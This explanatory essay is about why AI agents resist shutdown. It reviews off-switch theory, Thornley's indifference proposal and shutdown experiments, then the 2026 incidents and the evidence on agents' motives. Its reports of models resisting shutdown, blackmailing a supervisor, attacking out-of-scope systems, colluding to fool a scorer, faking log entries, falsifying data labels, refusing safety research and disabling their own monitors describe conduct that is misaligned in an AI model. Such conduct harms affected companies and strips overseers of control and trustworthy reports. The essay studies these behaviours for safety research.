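| 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

If a robot is completely certain of its goal, it expects deferring to a person who never errs to be only as good as acting on its own, and deferring to a person who might err to be worse. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that was wrongly certain of its goal would ignore a competent adult much as the car ignores the toddler.

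Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. The coding agent, for example, would have to ask about every line it changed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that can learn from what the person communicates, and finds that it still needs some uncertainty to leave the switch alone if the person isn't fully rational.

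The robot also has to be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. Its programmers expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. But because the agent is certain that satisfaction is all that matters, it might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

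Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is also limited because the robot can learn what people want only from the person's decision. If it could learn this in other ways, it might disable the switch first and find out afterwards. The game therefore supports deference only while the robot thinks it can learn something from people that it couldn't learn as well without them.

### Making the agent indifferent to how long it runs

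The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for something simpler that might work even if an agent's goals turned out badly. His shutdown theorems show why this is hard. In one theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and cares about interfering with the button only for its results. Such an agent will reliably prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

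Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument leaves out the request to shut down. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when asked. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that took the warning seriously might prefer to stop, and one that cared about people's wishes would have a reason to obey even if it thought they were wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem alone shows that catastrophic agents will be hard to stop. But an agent that is sure its plan is safe will learn little from the warning, as in the off-switch game, so whether it obeys would depend on how much it cares about people's wishes.

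Thornley doesn't want to rely on training agents to be averse to resisting shutdown, partly because such an aversion is complicated. Manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance but doing good work to avoid it doesn't, and this distinction depends on what people want. Reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation could make the training fail. Developers also can't reliably check what the agent has learned, and the agent could start working against them partway through training.

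*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent might prefer a productive one-day run to an unproductive run of the same length, but it would have no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run, however good or bad either was. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent would choose between them at random.

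This differs from valuing the runs equally. If two runs had equal utility, making one slightly better would make the agent prefer it, which is why the payoff for shutdown had to be so exact. Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, so a slight improvement doesn't create a preference. In his ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, yet always prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

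Thornley disputes the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time. He argues that real choices rarely fix how long an agent will run. They only change the probabilities, so every option leaves both short and long runs possible. He also argues that a competent agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips would allow shutdown rather than use up one paperclip resisting it.

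| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down later | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each run length, and it allows shutdown because that yields one more paperclip at either length. It behaves like a person who is certain they can't affect when they will die, and who might still save money but wouldn't pay for protection. The proposal's main attraction is that it works even when the agent has a bad goal.

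But people who thought they couldn't affect when they died might also be reckless, and so might the agent. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3, but theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. That is a good answer for a small theft, but not for damage people can't undo.

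The agent can also arrange in advance to prevent shutdown if things go well. Thornley expects this to be rare because doing so uses up resources. He thinks that copies of the agent would share its indifference, and that building a different kind of agent would take enough work for people to notice.

### Training agents to be indifferent

To train this indifference, researchers have an agent play the same game several times. Each game offers a short run and a long one, and the agent earns less for repeating its choice of length. In the version that Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used, the reward for collecting a coin is

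reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current game, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. The coin is worth c, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m stops long runs from earning more just because they offer more coins. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in the first two games has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again, and by about 1.11 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

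Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with simple agents, each trained in a single small grid world. Cullen and colleagues trained more capable agents and tested them in grid worlds they hadn't seen. Scores ranged from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing evenly between lengths). Their agents scored about 0.75, and ordinary agents scored 0. Their agents also collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents, perhaps because random choices stopped them from relying too much on their training worlds.

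Thorstad thinks this performance measure hides a large loss. An agent that chooses the short run half the time misses the coins it could have reached only in the long one, and that loss can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure leaves this out. Thornley could reply that deployed agents won't face such clear choices between run lengths, but the example of theft shows that indifference can still cause large losses when they don't.

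Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on descriptions of similar games. In 1,000 new examples, the trained version chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, while the ordinary version always chose the long run. They then gave both versions 100 scenarios in which they could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the trained version 47%.

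This is a big improvement, but it isn't what the theory predicts. The option that preserved oversight was better at each run length, so an agent of the kind Thornley describes would have chosen it every time. With two options, 47% looks much like random choice, which the model had learned in the games. Cullen and colleagues plan to test separately whether agents trained in this way refuse to give anything up for longer runs when the outcome is uncertain. Until someone shows that they do, the experiments are better evidence for the training method than for the conclusion that these agents will allow shutdown.

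### Telling the model what not to want

With language models, developers can also write the rule in ordinary words and train the model to follow it. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has told them not to treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources as ends in themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them not to seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine people's ability to correct them or shut them down, though they may still object openly.

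The phrase "as ends in themselves" does not cover a coding agent that interferes with the switch to finish its repairs, because the agent would be treating survival only as a means. Other parts of the Model Spec come closer to covering this case by telling models to stay within the scope of action agreed with the user.

Soares and colleagues were sceptical of adding prohibitions to a goal that conflicts with them. If an agent has a reason to mislead its programmers but is penalised for deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They had formal definitions of deception in mind, whereas a language model can understand the word in its ordinary sense. But models have sometimes broken rules they understood when doing so could improve their score.

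Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that tested explicit instructions to allow shutdown. Without such an instruction, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With the instruction, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models.

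Thorstad sees this as a reason to make shutdown requests clear and explain them, and he thinks training with more such requests could help. The results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions. But they come from short mathematics tasks in which continuing harmed nobody, and the rule was in the prompt. In a week-long job, an agent could lose track of the rule over thousands of steps and gradually stop following it.

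## What have controlled tests of language models found?

In controlled tests, language models have sometimes resisted shutdown, got round restrictions and attacked systems outside their assignment, even when nobody had told them to. The tests have been much less successful at showing why. Researchers put a model in an invented situation many times, change one detail and compare the results. Nobody gets hurt, but the model may notice that the situation is invented.

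### Carrying on after a shutdown warning

Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether thirteen models would resist being shut down. Each model had to solve a series of mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

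Telling o3 and GPT-5 to allow shutdown almost eliminated their resistance. But Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after the researchers made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, partly because it comes from one task and, in the runs with the instruction, mostly from one model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could even count against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with the instruction, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time without it.

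Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each set of instructions, and read the model's written reasoning. They used a stricter standard than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. Even a brief look at its files counted as a failure.

| What the instructions said | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
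|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply despite the simple instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its task, or at least save its progress. When the researchers sent the shutdown request after the model had handed in its answers, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. These results don't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in 1,000 runs.

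The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, and that the resistance suggested a risk of accidents more than a model pursuing its own goals. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own setup, it reduced resistance less than theirs did, which they took as further evidence that small differences in wording matter. Both groups agree that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task.

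People disagree about how worrying it is when a model avoids shutdown because it can't finish its problems while switched off. The theory of instrumental convergence never required a survival drive, and one of its defenders pointed out that it predicts exactly this reasoning. A model with a different task could reach the same conclusion. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people can avoid the worst long-term subgoals if they can set a model's goal in each session and add a rule that outranks it. The defender doubted that this would work for long, since developers can't write a separate rule for every harmful thing that might help with a task.

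A general rule, such as one against doing anything the developers would object to if they fully understood it, might cover many of these cases, but neither experiment tested such a rule in a long job. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

### Blackmail and protecting other models

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's wider study of such behaviour covered 16 models.

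The blackmail looks more deliberately planned than the continued work on mathematics problems, because the model had to combine two facts and predict how a person would react. But the researchers had supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, which usually lead to blackmail in thrillers, and the model had learned from human writing. It might have been acting to stay in operation, or continuing a familiar story. The distinction would make little difference to a real supervisor, because an agent with access to email could send the threat either way. It does matter for predicting behavior, because a model that was following a story should become less dangerous if its situation no longer resembled one.

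Imitation may also explain some results from a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports that they did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Protecting another model doesn't obviously help with an assigned task. If the cause is an aversion to harm, the model is pursuing something it values for its own sake, which differs from the resource gathering Bostrom described.

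*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions the general criticism that researchers find alarming behaviour in such experiments by deliberately searching for it. The criticism is partly statistical. Suppose researchers run 100 scenarios ten times each, and a model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in every run. There is about a 72% chance that it will misbehave in four or more of the ten runs of at least one scenario. If the researchers then report only that scenario, using the same ten runs, the model will seem to misbehave at least four times as often as it does. New runs of the scenario would correct the mistake.

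Searching for bad behaviour is useful because one clear case is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone. But a search can't establish how often the model would do so in ordinary work, or what usually causes it.

In *Propensity Inference*, the study that AISI's article summarises, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took precautions against this kind of circular analysis. They tested 23 models in 11 environments and measured how much 12 factors in the situation changed the models' behaviour. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out how best to reach a goal. For the coding agent with the Friday deadline, the chance of getting caught would be a strategic factor, but the style of its instructions would not.

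The strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the unsanctioned behaviour, so the models were not breaking rules only when they calculated a benefit, or only in reaction to surface details. An average over many models can also hide large differences between them.

### How newer models treat restrictions

Much of the recent evidence comes from tests that developers run before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether a model respects restrictions. OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards it applies to its released models.

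| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way past a warning or refused access | 64% | 19% |
| Made a serious attack on an off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

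The second row shows a problem with rewarding persistence in training. Customers usually want a model to look for another route when it meets an obstacle, but here the obstacle was a restriction that the model should have respected. OpenAI notes that most of these cases had low stakes. In the office test, the models did better when their instructions included a policy on when to stop and ask the user. Sol's rate fell to 8.0%, while Astra's fell less, to 3.0%, perhaps because it was already low.

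The off-limits systems in the third row were decoys. OpenAI chose some of the hardest cybersecurity problems it could find, including impossible ones, and placed a second copy of the answer somewhere the model had no permission to attack. Astra never went after the decoys, even though it solved only 1.3% of the problems honestly and would have had a strong reason to do so if it had cared only about finding the answer. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, but says it did not build training tasks to target this test. The result is therefore some evidence that an aversion to breaking rules can carry over to new situations, which is necessary if developers are to rely on it.

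The test is also narrow, with two kinds of decoy, and OpenAI warns that finding no attacks in it does not show that Astra will respect every boundary. Cheating is common in cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had each model produce the next step while another model simulated the software's responses. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, which for Astra is about once in every 1,600 tasks.

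In one flagged case, Astra set up an automatic helper to fix failing tests and gave it much broader permissions than the job required. In others, it used a secret credential without asking or changed a safeguard that was blocking a release the user wanted. These actions increased its access to systems, but each served its task. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The monitor judged no case from either Astra or Sol to be part of a wider plan. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol but received fewer flags overall.

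### Attacks outside the assigned scope

AISI's tests of the same model gave different results. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced every response from the simulated software and people, so the model being tested could not affect real systems. AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks and counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means reaching a target by compromising software that other people rely on.

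According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During these attacks, Astra deceived the simulated developers responsible for the software.

Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Ability may be part of the reason, since a weaker model could attempt a long attack and fail to complete it. But ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in attack activities at a higher rate. The tests also differed in the forbidden shortcuts they offered, and a model can learn to avoid one kind without learning to avoid another. OpenAI's decoys were part of the equipment surrounding the challenge, whereas AISI's scenario offered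 an apparently open route to the wider internet.

Clearer rules made a large difference here too. In AISI's test, as reported by OpenAI, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI announced later in September, and the two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. Even at a rate of 0.4%, a company that ran 1,000 such jobs would have about a 98% chance of at least one attack.

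Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. In runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to violations, Astra considered scope in its written reasoning every time, and it often went ahead anyway. In 81% of cases it tried to ask the user for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

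The agent asked for permission, as a system that cares about its users' wishes would, but it then accepted a reply it knew no person had written, which is harder to excuse. An agent that wanted only to finish its task might also ask, because permission would make its plan safer, and then accept any answer that wasn't a refusal. Researchers could test which explanation is right by changing the reply to a refusal in some runs and seeing whether the attacks stopped.

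According to AISI, the test's main limitation is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. The model often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. Suppose an agent gains 1 point of value from finishing the task but loses 20 from attacking a real system, because it cares about the people affected. If it can't finish any other way, attacking has positive expected value whenever it thinks there is less than a 5% chance that the target is real. An agent like this could attack in many simulated runs and still be safe in the real world, as long as it could tell the difference.

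A model might not be able to tell whether the systems it acts on are real. In one case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error exposed real systems to it. An agent that behaves well only towards targets it believes are real can do damage when it mistakes a real target for a simulated one.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to OpenAI's Astra, broke into AISI's most difficult simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The model was assigned these attacks, so they don't show what it would do without permission, but they do show that it would probably be good at attacking something if it ever decided to.

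### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave unusually well because it expects to be watched, or unusually badly because it thinks the situation isn't real. In DeepMind's shutdown test, when Gemini had no instruction about shutdown, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs in which it failed to comply. That share was 89% when it had been given a simple instruction to allow shutdown. Some of the apparent disobedience may have been an attempt to solve the puzzle Gemini thought the researchers had set.

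Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. This is consistent with Astra having falsified the labels out of concern for other models, but the warning about accuracy might also have made it more careful in general.

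But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Researchers can exclude runs in which a model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this with its simulation of staff tasks, in which Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. Among the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it has noticed. OpenAI found that Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning down, has more control over what it writes, and is less likely to include incriminating information, so it could recognise a test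 without mentioning it.

AISI made its testing more realistic by building software that imitates the settings in which companies use models. It used this software to see whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI considered this a risk if a model had learned to preserve or extend its own capabilities, or those of its successors. The experiment is one of the more direct tests of power-seeking, because the research could lead to tighter limits on models like the one doing it.

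The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage by any of four leading models. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research. Such refusals slow the research but are not hidden. AISI later found no unprompted sabotage by Astra either.

### Telling the explanations apart

The shutdown experiments suggest a way to tell whether a model stays on to finish a task or because it values staying on for its own sake. When the task no longer depends on the model, only one that values staying on should still resist shutdown.

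| Change to the test | If staying on is useful only for the task | If the model also values staying on for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | No reason to resist | Still has a reason to resist |
| An equally good model will take over the work | Little reason to resist | Still has a reason to resist |
| One problem remains instead of nine | Less reason to resist | The reason shrinks but does not disappear |

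DeepMind has tried the first of these changes, and all three models complied every time. This is fairly good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models. It doesn't rule out a weak one, which a stronger tendency to obey requests to stop might override.

Researchers could test for role-play by changing the story while keeping the incentives the same. For example, they could replace the supervisor's affair with a dull accounting error that he would be equally keen to hide. A model working out how to avoid shutdown would have as much reason to use the error as the affair, but a model following a familiar plot would probably use it less. Researchers could also keep the emails revealing the affair but give the supervisor no power over the shutdown. A model that still threatened him would not be doing so to avoid shutdown.

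Beliefs about whether a situation is real are harder to change, because a capable model may not believe what a prompt claims. Højmark and colleagues got around a similar problem by training copies of a model on invented documents that described different graders. Researchers could likewise train two copies on different documents about which kinds of systems are simulated, then give both copies the same test. If the copy that thought the targets were real stopped attacking them, that would support the innocent explanation of Astra's attacks.

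It would also help to know whether training strengthens instrumental reasoning. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, compares models trained in different ways, but finished models usually also differ in size and data, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Comparing versions of one model saved at different points in its training would make the effect of training easier to isolate.

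Most of these tests give a model its goal in the prompt, where another sentence can override it. Researchers could instead train a model over many tasks to pursue a harmless goal, such as keeping a set of files in order, and then ask it to shut down before it had finished. If clear instructions to allow shutdown stopped working as the trained goal grew stronger, developers could no longer rely on the prompt to prevent resistance.

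## What do the 2026 incidents show about agents' motives?

In the largest incident of 2026, the agents seem mainly to have wanted a passing score on a test. They sought access, information and one another's help because these looked useful for getting that score. They made little effort to stay in operation and rarely thought about people. Other incidents that year may have been mistakes, and at least one served no goal that anyone has identified. Unlike simulated tests, most of the incidents affected real systems, but nobody designed them to distinguish between motives.

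### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without open access to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and agents got into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

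OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding the solutions, but METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

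METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
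| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60 cases, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and in about 30 it was to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, had also taken part in the attack, and METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

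The agents' mistake about the scorer helps to narrow down what they wanted. An agent that cared only about finding the right answer would have stopped once it had it, and an agent that cared about following its instructions would have reported that it couldn't do the task. These agents kept going because they expected to fail the scorer's check. Similarly, o3's behaviour in the experiments depended on what it believed a grader would reward. This evidence doesn't show whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake.

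They also knew that they were exceeding their assignment. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. At most six agents in METR's transcripts considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

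### Access and information, but not survival

Three of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list are easy to recognise in what the agents did. They gathered resources, including access to other computers, looked for knowledge about the scorer, and built tools that hundreds of other agents could use. Cooperation isn't on his list, but it was also useful as a means to other goals. An agent stops running after it hands in its work, so it can't see how the scorer responds, but it can arrange for other agents to find out.

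The agents showed little self-preservation, and some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs in order to give the others information. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that going ahead was fairer. Another, with a very large budget left, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

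That agent believed it had already disqualified itself by seeing the answer too early, so it had little to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and that sacrificing its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up an expected 0.01 passes, and the others gain an expected 3 in total. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values another agent's pass at more than 1/300 of its own. The sacrifices therefore suggest that the agents cared about one another, though not necessarily very much.

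One agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This fits Bostrom's remark that software has little reason to protect one copy if another can finish the job. His theory explains less well why agents helped others with different tasks. METR saw very few explicit trades and no free-riding. Training is a simpler explanation. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it later found that some had also used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit.

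METR doesn't describe any agent trying to protect its final goals from change. Many instead let messages from agents they had never met redirect their work.

### Mistakes and unexplained behaviour

Anthropic's disclosures raise a different problem, because the models may not have known that they were acting on real systems. Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, describes four incidents that the company disclosed between July and September. In each, someone had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. One model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. If the models thought the real systems were part of the exercise, they were doing roughly what someone had asked, but to the wrong targets, and they could have caused the damage without having harmful goals.

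This explanation is less convincing for the incidents that AISI reported in August. In 10 of 122 runs of a security test, it recorded a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to get access to a service, and then tried to hide what it had done. AISI said it had never before seen such risks "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". A model that thought it was in a hacking exercise might also hide its actions, so the concealment alone doesn't prove that Mythos knew the people were real.

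OpenAI had further trouble with models that exceeded their assignments. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, two of the company's agents disabled or weakened their own monitoring during coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

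Some behaviour doesn't seem to have served any purpose. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that summarised its work to continue it later, and added unrelated instructions to the summaries. Some of these told it to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a similar case. An agent in training had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After a summary replaced its earlier record, it wrote software that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the software or sent an email. Schock (2026) adds in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* that the agent called the recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning and carried on after seeing its real task again. OpenAI suspects the behaviour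 was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but isn't certain.

Copying email does not help with a document about fitness, and mining cryptocurrency did not help with ROME's tasks. These cases are better evidence that training can give a model strange habits than that agents work out for themselves what would be useful.

### Gaming, faulty engineering or publicity

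OpenAI regards the July attack as reward hacking in an unusual situation. It blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time and messages from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) are ones that no model has solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents were also more likely to join the message board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

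OpenAI's account of training fits this explanation, but it makes the attack look less exceptional. During training, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward. Agents also probed systems outside their task more often as one training run progressed, and that run contributed to the main model in the attack. So the impossible tasks in July probably brought out a habit that earlier rewards had strengthened. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company treats its problem as mostly prosaic and, unlike METR, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

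Others put more weight on poor engineering. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents, but staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The agents' activity then caused an outage, and OpenAI made some repairs before restarting its security tests on 7 July. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader wanted OpenAI to retire ExploitGym because an agent with an impossible task has no honest way to score.

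Better engineering might well have prevented the attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could cut the rate of such break-ins to less than 1% of the rate in the test. This also suggests that whatever drove the agents wasn't strong enough to outweigh clear instructions. But the engineering faults mostly explain how the agents could attack Hugging Face, not why so many agents that recognised the attack as out of scope took part in it.

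John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is suspicious of how companies present these incidents. He told Anadolu that OpenAI has always had an interest in exaggerating what its systems can do, because doing so attracts investment and could lead to regulation that puts large AI companies at the centre of oversight. He accepts that agents pursue their assigned goals in ways their operators didn't intend, but doesn't think this amounts to the runaway AI of science fiction.

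Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replies that similar behaviour has turned up in other tests, including AISI's, so it is hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt. Hugging Face had also disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did. Thickstun's argument is a good reason to be careful with a company's explanation of an incident, but it gives little reason to doubt that this one happened.

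### Loss of control without hostility

Stuart Russell describes the incidents as "significant loss of control events" and points out that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July case fits that definition at least partly, because the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. However, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

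Russell says that OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam, and they decided to steal information to do it. He doesn't attribute any unusual motive to them. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since an agent can escape control while still pursuing a good score.

Paul Christiano goes further, saying in his summary with Wiblin that the July case followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. Agents that were supposed to be separate found one another, organised shared projects, broke into another company and then took over the computers running their own test. The main differences were that they didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

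METR's evidence supports his claim that the agents weren't hostile to people. At least 20% of the agents in its data were interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries, apparently as tests. When the agents explained this in their reasoning, they were trying to trick the automatic scorer, and they only rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

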